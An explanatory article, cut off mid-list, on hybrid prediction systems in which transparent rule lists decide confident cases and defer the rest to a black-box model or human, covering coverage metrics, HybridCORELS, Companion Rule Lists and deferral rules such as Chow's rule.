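# Hybrid systems in which a transparent model decides the confident cases and defers the rest

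## What these systems are and how they are measured

A hybrid interpretable model is a prediction system with two parts. The first is a transparent model, usually a handful of if-then rules, whose whole logic a person can follow. It decides the cases it covers and sends the rest to a recipient, which may be a person or an opaque model such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees. Most of the research concerns decisions in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where the people affected have good reason to ask why a decision was made.

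Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, give a small example. They trained it on the COMPAS data set, 6,150 records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The data set takes its name from a commercial risk score that US courts use. The task is to predict whether a person will re-offend within two years, and the model runs as follows:

1. No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no re-offence.
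2. More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: predict re-offence.
3. One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no re-offence.
4. Anyone else: a random forest decides.

The first three lines form a decision list, in which the system tries the rules in order and the first match gives the answer. For a man of 45 with two prior crimes, the first rule does not match because he has a record, and the second does not match because he is too old. The third matches, so the prediction is no re-offence. He can see that the result depends on his age and his number of prior crimes, and he can check that the court has both right.

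A 22-year-old woman with one prior crime matches none of the three rules, since all of them require an age of at least 24. Her record therefore goes to the random forest, which makes a prediction by combining the outputs of many decision trees, without giving reasons that anyone could follow. She learns only that no rule applied to her from the transparent part.

On test data, the three rules decided 42.7% of cases and the whole system was right in 68.1%. The share of cases that the transparent part decides is the system's coverage, which several of the papers call "transparency". The share that the rules and the forest together get right is the system accuracy.

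### The definition

Ferry and colleagues define a hybrid model as a triplet of a complex model, a simple model and a region of the space of possible inputs. The simple model predicts the cases inside the region, and the complex model predicts the rest. Coverage is the probability that a new case falls inside the region, which researchers estimate in practice as the share of observed cases that do. The system is a black box at a coverage of zero and an ordinary interpretable model at a coverage of one. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. The definition doesn't require deferred cases to go to a machine, so a human reviewer can take the place of the complex model.

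The region serves as a deferral rule, which determines whether the transparent part decides a case or passes it on. In the COMPAS model, the region consists of all cases that match at least one rule, so the same three lines determine both who gets a transparent decision and what that decision is. Other designs train a separate model, called a gate, to sort the cases.

Coverage measures which part of a hybrid made each decision, but not whether the other part would have decided differently. Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with four toy hybrids that give the same prediction for every input, yet assign different regions to the simple model. Coverage also doesn't measure confidence. In one rule list that they trained on US census records to predict employment, the best rule was right 84.8% of the time and the worst 60.0%, but people caught by either rule count as covered.

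### How this differs from explaining a model afterwards

A more familiar approach than a hybrid system is to use an opaque model for every case and then explain its outputs, often by fitting a simpler model to them. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, reserve "transparency" for models that people can inspect directly and "explainability" for these after-the-fact techniques. They warn that such explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

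Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation that agreed with a black-box model on everything would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and readers cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

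Rudin's main example is the COMPAS score, whose formula is a trade secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate the scores well even if the real formula does not use it. Other groups also tried to reconstruct the formula. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), they relied on ProPublica's limited set of features and so could misattribute the influence of any feature missing from it. Only the designers of COMPAS could check any of these conclusions, including that paper's own.

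Secrecy is only part of the problem. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula with four inputs and trained several kinds of model that all predicted the scores well. Li then applied SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. The formula gives credit utilisation slightly more weight than past delinquencies (25 against 24), but for one of the neural networks SHAP reversed the order (22.6 against 25.4). Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences between the trained models rather than a fault in SHAP, but someone who sees a single explanation cannot tell the two apart.

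A hybrid avoids this difficulty for the cases its rules cover, because the rules themselves make the decision. Wang (2018), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, compares the arrangement to a hospital, where a nurse or resident can diagnose a patient with textbook symptoms by standard reasoning and experienced doctors handle the irregular cases. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, base the approach on the idea that the best model overall need not be the best everywhere, so a simple model may do as well or nearly as well on part of the data.

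Only people inside the transparent model's region benefit. The woman of 22 is outside it, so she is no better informed than she would have been under the random forest alone. Wang and Lin suggest attaching an explanation method to the black box for such cases, but this would bring back all the faults just described, though for fewer people.

Rudin would question whether the opaque part is needed. Her paper includes another three-rule list for the Broward County data, produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short rule list. It uses only age, sex and prior offences, and it decides every case. *Learning certifiably optimal rule lists for categorical data* (2019) reports a mean test accuracy of 66.5% for CORELS lists on this problem and 66.0% for the COMPAS score. The hybrid's 68.1% is higher, and Ferry and colleagues report that it also beats the random forest working alone.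 But they tested on a fifth of the data, about 1,230 people, so that figure has a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points, and they picked this model as an illustration. Its 1.6-point advantage over a fully readable list could be mostly noise. Wang and Lin have in mind problems where every interpretable model is noticeably less accurate than the black box, and recidivism in Broward County is at best a weak example.

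### How the accuracies combine

The accuracy of a hybrid is a weighted average over the two groups of cases:

system accuracy = coverage × accuracy on covered cases + (1 − coverage) × recipient's accuracy on deferred cases

Ferry and colleagues use the same identity, written in terms of errors, in their theoretical analysis. The arithmetic is simple, but the last term is easy to get wrong. Suppose an opaque model is right on 90% of all cases, with 96% accuracy on the easy 70% and 76% on the rest. A developer then finds rules that are 95% accurate on the easy cases and uses them there instead of the opaque model.

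| Cases | Share of caseload | Opaque model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 96% | 95% (rules) |
| Remaining | 30% | 76% | 76% (opaque model) |
| All | 100% | 90.0% | 89.3% |

The hybrid's accuracy is 89.3% (0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 76%), slightly below the opaque model's overall 90%. The opaque model's average accuracy is the wrong number to use for the deferred cases, because the rules have already decided the easy ones. Using 90% instead of 76% in the last term would give 93.5% and make the hybrid look clearly better than the model it partly replaces.

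If the opaque model stays the same, its performance on the deferred cases appears in both totals and cancels out. The change in accuracy therefore equals the coverage multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the rules and the opaque model on the covered cases. Here that is 0.70 × (95% − 96%), a loss of 0.7 points. A hybrid can beat its own opaque model only if the rules are more accurate on the cases they cover.

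The shortcut fails when the recipient changes, for instance if the developer retrains the opaque model or sends the deferred cases to staff. Then only the recipient's accuracy on the deferred cases matters, and a recipient with lower overall accuracy can be the better choice. For example, a reviewer might be right on 85% of all cases, five points below the opaque model, but on 80% of the deferred ones. With that reviewer, the system would be right on 90.5% of all cases.

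Ferry and colleagues built two systems that show how much the split matters. Both predict employment from census records of Texas residents, both have coverage of about 80%, and both use AdaBoost, another method that combines many small models, as the opaque part. The researchers chose the first system's rules taking into account which cases would be left for AdaBoost, and the second system's rules purely for their own accuracy. AdaBoost was right on 71.9% of the deferred cases in the first system and 60.4% in the second, and the system accuracies were 73.7% and 71.7%. The identity implies that the rules themselves were about 74.1% accurate in the first system and 74.5% in the second. The second system's rules were slightly more accurate because many of the people who share identical recorded features but differ in the outcome were deferred to AdaBoost, and no model can get all of those cases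 right.

For the same reason, readers cannot work out how well either part performs from coverage and system accuracy alone. With 42.7% coverage and 68.1% accuracy, the COMPAS model could have rules that are right on 75% of their cases and a forest that is right on 63% of the others. The rules could also be right on 80% and the forest on 59%. The forest's accuracy is the figure that matters for the woman of 22.

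Most methods can trade accuracy for coverage, so a single pair of values is little help in judging a method. Wang and Lin therefore plot accuracy against coverage as a curve, which runs from the black box at zero coverage to a fully interpretable model at one. They also track the size of the transparent part, for example by counting the conditions in its rules. Without a limit on size, a system could raise its coverage by adding rules until nobody could follow the list.

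### Origins, and two questions

These systems draw on three lines of research. The oldest is the reject option, which lets a classifier abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970, and separate abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is unlike anything in the training data. Selective prediction generalises the idea. It judges a model by its coverage and its average loss on the cases it accepts, so the score ignores what happens to the rejected cases (*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, 2026). Learning to defer also counts the rejected cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) credits the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), its distinguishing feature is that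 it explicitly models the performance of the fallback, which is usually a human expert. Hybrid rule sets also date from 2018, when Wang first posted the paper with the hospital comparison. Wang and Lin added linear models in 2019, Pan, Wang and Hara moved to ordered rule lists in 2020, and Ferry and colleagues followed in 2023 with a version of CORELS that lets the user set a minimum coverage.

Whether such a system is worth building depends partly on how much coverage it can reach before accuracy suffers, on benchmark data and on the caseloads of real institutions. If the rules can decide only a tenth of the cases, a black box still decides most people's cases.

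The other question is whether anyone can trust the deferral rule. A rule list defers a case only when no rule matches, so it still decides cases where the matching rule is wrong. The first COMPAS rule would cover a 60-year-old first-time offender in any state and any year, although the evidence behind it comes from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014. The list has no check for whether a case comes from a different place or time.

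## Learning the transparent rules

In a hybrid, the best choice of rules and the best choice of black box depend on each other. The rules determine which cases the black box handles, and where rules would help most depends on the black box's mistakes. Training both at once might produce the best system, but it would require a single mathematical framework for two very different kinds of model. Ferry and colleagues leave joint training as an open problem, and existing methods train one part and then the other.

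### Which part to train first

Developers usually start with the black box. They train one on all the data, or take a model already in use, and then look for rules that could replace it on some of the cases. This suits an institution that has a good model and wants more transparency without starting again. The rule learner can also place rules where the black box makes mistakes. Wang and Lin note that the rule learner needs only the black box's predictions on the training cases, which a company could supply without revealing how its model works.

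One weakness of training the black box first is that it learns to handle every case, although it will receive only those the rules leave. Another weakness can arise when both parts learn from the same data. A flexible model makes fewer mistakes on its training cases than on new ones, so the rules compare less well with it in training than they would in use.

Ferry and colleagues proposed the reverse order in 2023. The developer first chooses rules for the cases that look easy, then trains the black box with the remaining cases in mind. This lets the black box specialise, but the developer has to choose the rules without knowing which mistakes the black box will make, so the rules cannot correct them.

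The obvious way to specialise the black box is to train it on the deferred cases alone. If the rules cover 90% of the caseload, though, only a tenth of the data is left, and a complex model easily overfits such a small sample. Ferry and colleagues instead keep all the training cases and give the deferred ones more weight:

weight of case i = e^(α·dᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(α·dⱼ)

Here dᵢ is 1 if the rules defer case i and 0 if they cover it, and dividing by the sum over all training cases makes the weights add up to one. The developer sets α. At α = 0 every case counts equally. At α = 1 a mistake on a deferred case counts about 2.7 times as much as one on a covered case, and at α = 2 about 7.4 times as much. If the rules cover 80 cases out of 100, the 20 deferred cases carry 20% of the total weight at α = 0, 40% at α = 1 and 65% at α = 2.

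Ferry and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 10 on three data sets. With AdaBoost as the black box, α = 2 improved its test accuracy on the deferred cases in 93% of the experiments. Too much specialisation sometimes led to overfitting when the rules covered nearly all cases. The largest gain was 2.27 percentage points, on the Texas employment data with a minimum coverage of 95%. But the black box decided only about 5% of those cases, so system accuracy rose by roughly a tenth of a point.

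### What the rules should optimise

Ferry and colleagues write the goal of learning a hybrid as a single quantity to minimise:

objective = system error + λ × number of rules + β × uncovered share

System error is one minus the system accuracy. The second term adds a fixed penalty λ for every rule, which keeps the list short enough to read. The third adds a penalty for each case that the rules leave to the black box. Wang subtracts a reward for coverage instead, which is equivalent. Wang and Lin's count of conditions can replace the number of rules, so that a model with a few very long rules does not count as simple.

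The two prices are easier to interpret by considering one extra rule. Suppose it would take over a share s of the caseload from the black box. The charge for uncovered cases falls by β × s, the charge for length rises by λ, and the system error changes by s times the difference in error between the rule and the black box on those cases. The rule therefore lowers the objective only if

rule's error − black box's error < β − λ/s

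β is roughly how much accuracy the developer will give up on a case for a transparent decision. With β = 0.05 and λ = 0.001, a rule that decides 10% of cases may be up to four percentage points less accurate on them than the black box. A rule that decides only 2% must be more accurate than the black box to be worth adding.

If β were zero, every rule would have to beat the black box, and coverage could be very low. Rule sets that work without a black box can also have low coverage. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) reports that recent algorithms often produce sets that are very accurate but cover less than 10% of cases. A learner that can choose which cases to cover can easily be accurate on them.

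The objective is easy to compute for any one list, but there are far too many lists to try them all. The methods below all choose rules from a set of candidates, usually generated by a program that finds every combination of conditions that occurs often enough in the data. For their comparison, Ferry and colleagues divided numerical features into ranges, kept combinations of one or two conditions that matched at least 1% of cases, and capped the set at 300. The COMPAS data yielded 230 candidates, which can form about 12 million ordered lists of three rules and more than 600 billion lists of five.

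### Improving a model by random changes

Wang's Hybrid Rule Sets use one set of rules to predict a positive outcome and another to predict a negative one. The system checks the positive rules first, then the negative ones, and sends a case to the black box if no rule matches. In a heart disease example, one positive rule covers patients under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, and another combines high cholesterol with two further test results. The only negative rule covers patients over 40 whose chest pain is not type 4. A 50-year-old patient could match both the cholesterol rule and the negative rule, and the system would then predict heart disease because it checks the positive rules first.

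To find the two sets, Wang starts with no rules at all, so that the black box decides everything, and then makes thousands of small changes. Each round makes one of three kinds of change, chosen with about equal probability:

1. Remove a rule, to make the model shorter.
2. Add a rule, to raise coverage.
3. Pick a case that the system gets wrong and try to repair it. If the black box made the mistake, the algorithm adds a rule that covers the case and gives the right answer. If a positive rule made it, the algorithm removes that rule. If a negative rule made it, the algorithm either removes the rule or adds a positive one that overrides it.

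The algorithm then recomputes the objective. It keeps any change that improves the objective and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, with a probability that falls over the rounds. This technique, called simulated annealing, helps the search escape points where any one change would worsen the objective but two or three together would improve it.

Wang also proves bounds that keep the search away from models that cannot be optimal. For instance, a model's length penalty cannot exceed its total objective, so if the best model so far scores 0.20 and each rule adds 0.01 to the objective, an optimal model has at most 20 rules. Whenever the current model has more rules than that, the next change must be a removal.

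Each run gives one model with one level of coverage. A user who wants more coverage has to change β and run the search again. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) introduces Companion Rule Lists, which remove the need for another run. A Companion Rule List orders the rules from most to least accurate and lets the user hand over to the black box after any rule. A list of three rules therefore contains three hybrids of increasing coverage, and the user can choose among them without retraining.

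Their example, which predicts delinquency from a survey of young people, shows what a user would see. The first rule uses burglary by friends and attacks with a weapon, and the second covers boys who have tried smoking. The last two columns of the table follow from the figures that Pan and colleagues give for each rule.

| Stop after | Share covered by this rule | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy on the same cases | Total coverage | Total loss of system accuracy |
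|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 83.7% | 0 points |
| Rule 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 90.3% | 0.2 points |
| Rule 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 97.1% | 0.6 points |
| Rule 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 99.7% | 1.1 points |

Stopping after the first rule looks like the obvious choice here. The fourth rule is hardly better than a coin toss, although it covers only about 21 people if these figures come from the 20% of the 4,023 records that each test held back.

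Since nobody knows in advance where a user will stop, Pan and colleagues train the list to do well on average over all levels of coverage. To do this, they maximise the area under the curve of system accuracy against coverage, minus a charge for each rule. If Aₘ and Tₘ are the system accuracy and coverage after m rules, the area is

½ × Σₘ (Aₘ + Aₘ₋₁) × (Tₘ − Tₘ₋₁)

In another of their examples, for credit, the first rule brings coverage to 40% and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. The second brings coverage to 70% with a total loss of 0.3 points, and the complete list covers everyone with a total loss of 2.8 points. By this formula, the average accuracy is 0.58 points below the black box's, and most of that gap comes from the last 30% of cases.

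The search resembles Wang's. It starts from three rules and makes 50,000 random changes, each of which adds a rule, removes one, swaps two, or replaces one with another from the stock.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether it helps to take the black box into account when learning the rules, and found a small benefit. They compared their companion lists with lists from CORELS and a second algorithm, SBRL. Both of these algorithms learned their lists without the black box, which was added afterwards. With a random forest as the black box, the companion lists had the largest area on seven of eight data sets, but they never beat the better of the two alternatives by more than 0.011, or about one percentage point of average accuracy.

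The case for letting users choose the stopping point rests on a survey of 154 people, mostly students. Each question asked them to choose between a rule and a black box, given the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% would take the rule if it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms, and about 60% would if it was 5% less accurate. At least 30% preferred the rule even when it was 25% less accurate. The choices were hypothetical, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how a doctor or a loan officer would choose. But the answers varied enough to suggest that a developer who sets one value of β for everyone will displease many users.

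### Choosing one rule at a time

Random search cannot rule out the existence of a much better model. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler procedure with provable guarantees. The developer sets a minimum rule size and a coverage target. The algorithm repeatedly picks the rule with the lowest error rate among those that are still large enough, sets aside the cases it covers, and stops once it reaches the target.

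Take 100 training cases, a minimum rule size of 20 cases and a coverage target of 50%, with three candidate rules.

| Rule | Cases and mistakes at the start | Cases and mistakes after B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 cases, 2 mistakes (5.0%) | 30 cases, 1 mistake (3.3%) |
| B | 30 cases, 1 mistake (3.3%) | already chosen |
| C | 10 cases, 0 mistakes | still too small |

Rule C makes no mistakes but covers too few cases to qualify, so the algorithm picks B first. Ten of A's cases, including one of its two mistakes, also match B and are removed. That leaves A with 30 new cases, including one mistake. The algorithm adds A, which brings coverage to 60%, and stops. The finished list applies B, then A, and defers the other 40 cases. It makes two mistakes on the 60 cases it covers.

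The minimum size excludes C because ten cases are little evidence. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time would still get all ten right about a third of the time. Without a minimum size, an algorithm choosing among hundreds of small candidates would mostly pick rules that were right by chance.

The theorem compares the result with any list that could have been made from the same basic rules. Suppose one such list has k rules, covers a share c of the training cases and is wrong on a share b of the cases it covers. With suitable settings, the algorithm will find a list with at most 4k rules that covers a share of at least c/2 and is wrong on a share of at most 4b of the cases it covers. More generally, for any u and v with 0 < u < v < 1, a minimum rule size of u × c/k and a coverage target of (1 − v) × c give at most k/u rules, coverage of at least (1 − v) × c and a mistake rate of at most b/(v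 − u). The first set of bounds uses u = 1/4 and v = 1/2.

The proof divides the ideal list's cases into k groups, one for each rule that decides them. Until the algorithm reaches its target, at least half of these cases are still available. The minimum rule size is a quarter of the average group's original size, so the groups that have shrunk below it contain at most a quarter of the ideal list's cases in total. At least another quarter must therefore be in groups that are large enough to choose. Even if all of the ideal list's mistakes fall in that quarter, the mistake rate there is at most 4b, so at least one group has a rate no higher than that. The algorithm takes the best rule available, so each rule it adds also has a mistake rate of at most 4b. The minimum size also limits the list to 2k rules, because each rule adds at least c/(4k) and the target is c/2.

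The guarantee is weaker in practice than it may sound. If the ideal list has five rules, covers 60% of cases and is wrong on 5% of them, the theorem allows a list of 20 rules that covers 30% of cases and is wrong on 20% of those, which few institutions would use. The learned rules may also be longer than those in the ideal list. The third group in the proof, for example, consists of cases that match the third rule and neither of the first two, so the algorithm needs candidate rules that express such combinations, joining up to k basic conditions. The right settings depend on k and c, which nobody knows beforehand.

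The theorem also concerns the training data. Frost and colleagues give a separate formula for how many training cases are needed to keep coverage and the mistake rate on new data close to their training values. For a list of four rules chosen from 300 candidates, with coverage of at least 50%, it takes about 960,000 cases to be 95% sure that both are within five percentage points of those values. This is a worst-case figure, and much smaller samples will often be enough, but most data sets in this field have fewer than 50,000 records.

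The biggest omission is the black box, which plays no part in choosing the rules, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the accuracy of the whole system. As the Texas employment example showed, a rule list chosen only for its own accuracy can leave the black box with cases that no model could get right.

Frost and colleagues handle this with a practical check in their experiments. They try several minimum rule sizes, allow at most three conditions in a rule, and keep the settings that give the best accuracy across all levels of coverage. They then cut the list at the largest number of rules that keeps the whole system's error on held-out data no more than half a percentage point above the black box's. That check seems more useful to a developer than the theorem, though it comes without a proof.

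### Searching all the lists

HybridCORELS, Ferry and colleagues' version of CORELS for hybrids, finds the rule list with the lowest objective and proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better.

The search begins with an empty list and extends it one rule at a time, so that the possible lists form a tree. What makes this feasible is a way of discarding whole branches. For any partial list, the algorithm calculates the lowest score that any extension of it could reach:

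lowest possible score = (mistakes so far + unavoidable mistakes on the rest) ÷ all cases + λ × (number of rules + 1)

The first matching rule decides each case, so later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. Some mistakes are also unavoidable because people with identical records can have different outcomes, as in the Texas employment data. Suppose that three rules have made 220 mistakes in 1,000 cases, that 60 mistakes on the remaining cases are unavoidable, and that each rule adds 0.01 to the score. Any extension has at least four rules, so it cannot score below 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32. If the algorithm has already found a model that scores 0.30, it can drop every list that begins with those three rules. This strategy is called branch and bound.

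The user sets a minimum coverage, and the algorithm accepts a list as the best so far only if the list meets it. It still explores lists below the minimum, because extending them might raise their coverage enough. Other requirements can be added in the same way. Jabbar Zare and colleagues added one that limits differences in coverage between demographic groups. Because the minimum controls coverage directly, β is hardly needed, and Ferry and colleagues set it so low that it only breaks ties between lists that are equally accurate and equally short.

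HybridCORELS has two versions, one for each order of training. HybridCORELS-Post learns the rules after the black box is trained. It counts the black box's actual mistakes on the deferred cases, so its objective contains the true system error on the training data. HybridCORELS-Pre learns the rules before the black box is trained, so it has no mistakes to count and assumes the black box will make only unavoidable ones.

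HybridCORELS-Pre optimistically assumes that the future black box will be as good as any model can be. Under this assumption, adding a rule can never reduce the error, so HybridCORELS-Pre adds rules only to reach the minimum coverage. In the experiments, its coverage was very close to the minimum the user had set. HybridCORELS-Post may exceed the minimum, because a rule that corrects enough of the black box's mistakes is worth adding.

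The proof of optimality applies only to the training data and to one set of candidate rules. In HybridCORELS-Pre, it applies to the whole system only if the black box is perfect. The proof also requires the search to finish. Ferry and colleagues limited each run to an hour of computing time and 8 GB of memory, and a run that reaches either limit returns its best list without a proof. Vidal and Ferry describe scale as the main obstacle for such exact methods, though they also report that general-purpose solvers for related problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

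Exact search has a modest advantage in accuracy. Ferry and colleagues found that both versions of HybridCORELS did as well as or better than the two random-search methods on almost all combinations of data set and black box. The exception was HybridCORELS-Pre on the employment data at coverage above 85%. The methods can also learn similar models. In one example from the employment data, the companion list and both HybridCORELS lists shared several rules, and the three systems had accuracies between 73.7% and 74.0%.

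### Getting the coverage one asked for

The methods differ more in how well a user can control coverage. Ferry and colleagues ran Hybrid Rule Sets repeatedly at each of 20 values of β, changing only the random seed, which determines the program's random choices. Coverage varied considerably between runs with the same β, and a higher β did not reliably increase it. On the UCI Adult data, which is used to predict income from census records, coverage jumped from zero to about 50% when β reached roughly 0.01, so a developer who wanted 30% would have had trouble finding a setting for it.

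Each run of Companion Rule Lists offers several levels of coverage, but the levels depend on the seed. Over ten seeds on the COMPAS data, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75% in half of the runs, because the list had no stopping point in between. On the Adult data, a user who wanted at least 25% would have had to accept 50% in half of the runs. The extra coverage usually reduces accuracy, since the later rules in a list are usually less accurate.

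A hard minimum on coverage solves this problem. Any list that HybridCORELS returns meets the minimum on the training data. For HybridCORELS-Pre, coverage on test data was very close to coverage in training and varied little between five random splits. This holds as long as new cases resemble the training cases.

An institution can fix the share of transparent decisions at 50%, but whether a particular person is in that half may depend on which examples happened to be in the training data. Jabbar Zare and colleagues retrained all four hybrid methods from Ferry and colleagues' comparison on 1,000 resampled versions of the training data, then compared models with almost the same accuracy and similar coverage. When coverage was between 25% and 75%, many people received a transparent decision from some of these models and a black-box decision from others. Both versions of HybridCORELS had this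 problem too.

### Is there a best level of coverage?

Ferry and colleagues argue that as simple rules take over cases from a complex model, accuracy may rise before it falls. A complex model can overfit, and letting rules decide the easy cases may prevent some of that. Their theory predicts a "sweet spot", a level of coverage (the share of cases the rules decide) at which a hybrid generalises best.

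The prediction comes from an upper bound on the probability that a hybrid with no mistakes in training will have an error above some level ε on new cases. Let q be the coverage, M the number of training cases, S the number of simple models that the learner can choose from and K the much larger number of complex ones. If the right division of cases between the two parts is known in advance, the bound is

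K × ((1 − q)e^(−ε) + q)^M + S × (qe^(−ε) + 1 − q)^M − (K − 1)q^M − (S − 1)(1 − q)^M

The first term concerns the black box. A bad black box can look perfect in training if every case either goes to the rules or happens to be one that it gets right. Higher coverage makes this more likely, because fewer cases are left to reveal its errors. The second term is the equivalent for the rules, which have too little data when coverage is low. The last two terms adjust for samples in which either the black box or the rules receive no cases.

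The bound is lowest at a value of q between the extremes. Ferry and colleagues calculate this value for simple models that are depth-three decision trees on 200 yes-or-no features, a class of about 3 × 10¹⁸ trees. The best coverage rises as the training set grows and falls as the black box becomes more complex, because the black box then needs more of the data.

They warn against taking these values literally. The bound assumes that some hybrid makes no mistakes, but models for COMPAS are wrong on nearly a third of cases. The bound is also loose, because it adds up the failure probabilities of all the possible models as if no two could fail together.

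The proof behind the sweet spot is also too strict, because it requires each part to have an error below ε on its own cases, however few those are. A bad rule that covers 1% of the caseload therefore counts as a failure, although it can raise the system's error by at most one percentage point. As a result, the bound is too pessimistic at low coverage, and at zero coverage it exceeds one and is uninformative. It therefore cannot show that a hybrid is better than the black box alone, which is the interesting part of the prediction.

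In the experiments, hybrids from HybridCORELS-Pre were consistently most accurate at intermediate coverage on only one of three data sets, COMPAS. At that coverage they beat the black box on its own, as the three-rule COMPAS list did. On the employment and Adult data, accuracy stayed about level up to 70% coverage, which is useful, but it did not peak at intermediate coverage.

The COMPAS peak also did not appear with the methods that train the black box first, although the bound does not depend on the order of training. Ferry and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason is the weakness described earlier. A black box that has overfitted its training cases looks better than it is, so a learner that compares rules with it will reject rules that would have helped on new cases. HybridCORELS-Pre does not compare its rules with a black box.

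A developer would therefore try many levels of coverage and measure the results. Ferry and colleagues tried 12 minimum coverage levels between 10% and 97.5%. They trained on 60% of the data, chose the best models on another 20%, and reported accuracy on the final 20%, which they had not used in either step.

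## Choosing the rule that defers cases

Rule-list methods such as HybridCORELS defer a case to the black box when no rule matches it. A developer can instead defer the cases on which a model has low confidence, or train a separate gating model to select which cases to defer.

| Deferral rule | When it defers | What a reader can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules' own region | No rule matches | Exactly which cases go to the recipient | Whether the recipient does any better on them |
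| Confidence threshold | The model's estimated chance of being right is below a cut-off | The cut-off and the estimate for each case | Whether the estimate is accurate, and where it comes from if the model is complex |
| Separately trained gate | Another model predicts that the recipient will do better | Usually only the gate's output | Why the gate sent one case to the rules and a similar one to the recipient |

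With a readable model, the confidence threshold can also be easy to understand. In a rule-based model, everyone who matches a rule gets the same confidence, which is the share of past cases that the rule got right, so raising the threshold removes the least accurate rules. Stopping a Companion Rule List early has much the same effect, because its rules run from most to least accurate. For a points score, the threshold becomes a pair of cut-offs. A lender might refuse applicants with fewer than three points, accept those with more than seven and defer everyone in between.

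### Chow's rule and the fallible recipient

Confidence thresholds go back to Chow's work on the reject option in 1970. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1 and a deferral costs d. If the model gives its top class a probability of p, its chance of a mistake is 1 − p, so deciding costs 1 − p on average. Deciding is at least as cheap as deferring when 1 − p ≤ d, which gives Chow's rule:

decide if p ≥ 1 − d

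If one mistake is as bad as five deferrals, d is 0.2 and the model decides whenever it is at least 80% sure. With two classes, p is never below 0.5, so the model never needs to defer if d is 0.5 or more.

Chow's rule charges the same price for every deferral, whatever the recipient then does with the case. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this is the special case of a recipient who is always right. They derive the best rule for a recipient who makes mistakes. Let m be the model's chance of being right on a particular case, r the recipient's chance on the same case, and c the cost of asking. Deciding costs 1 − m on average and deferring costs 1 − r + c, so the best rule is:

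defer if r − c > m

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) had proved the version with no cost of asking in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

The two rules can disagree. A lender's staff might be right on 90% of applications, with a cost of 0.05 for each review. An average deferral then costs 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the lender sets d to 0.15 and the model decides when it is at least 85% sure. For one applicant with an irregular income, the model is 70% sure, and staff are right on only 60% of similar applications.

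| | Comparison | Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.70 < 0.85 | Defer | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Rule for a fallible recipient | 0.60 − 0.05 < 0.70 | Decide | 0.30 |

Chow's rule can defer an application that the model is unsure about because it is difficult, even if staff find it harder still. It can also leave the model to decide a case that should go to staff. If the model were 88% sure of an application and staff were right on 99% of similar ones, Chow's rule would let the model decide, even though the expected cost would be 0.12, compared with 0.06 for a review.

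The better rule requires estimating r for each kind of case from the recipient's past decisions on cases with known outcomes. Many institutions lack such records. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### When confidence is enough

Sometimes the lender doesn't need that estimate. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on the model's true chance of being right is optimal if that chance ranks cases in the same order as the model's advantage over the recipient. The simplest example is a recipient who is equally accurate on every case. Then r is constant, and the best rule is Chow's rule with a threshold at r − c, even if the recipient makes mistakes.

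The model's stated confidence may differ from its true accuracy. A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases where it is 80% sure, and so on for every level of confidence. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) proves that if the recipient is equally accurate on all cases, poor calibration adds no more to the average loss than the calibration error itself. A threshold leads to the wrong choice only when the stated confidence and the true accuracy fall on opposite sides of it. For example, if the threshold is 0.85, the stated confidence is 0.88 and the true accuracy is 0.82, the model wrongly keeps the case. This adds 0.03 to the expected loss, which is less than the 0.06 gap between confidence and accuracy. Other methods can certify a threshold on held-out data.

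Jitkrittum and colleagues also tested three situations in which confidence should fail, using image classifiers:

- **A specialist recipient.** A small general model deferred to a larger one that had trained on every available picture of dogs but few pictures of anything else. The confidence threshold sent it difficult pictures of all kinds, including many that the small model would have handled better.
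- **Noisy labels.** The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. Neither model could do well on these classes, so deferring them achieved nothing, but the small model's low confidence meant that the threshold kept doing so.
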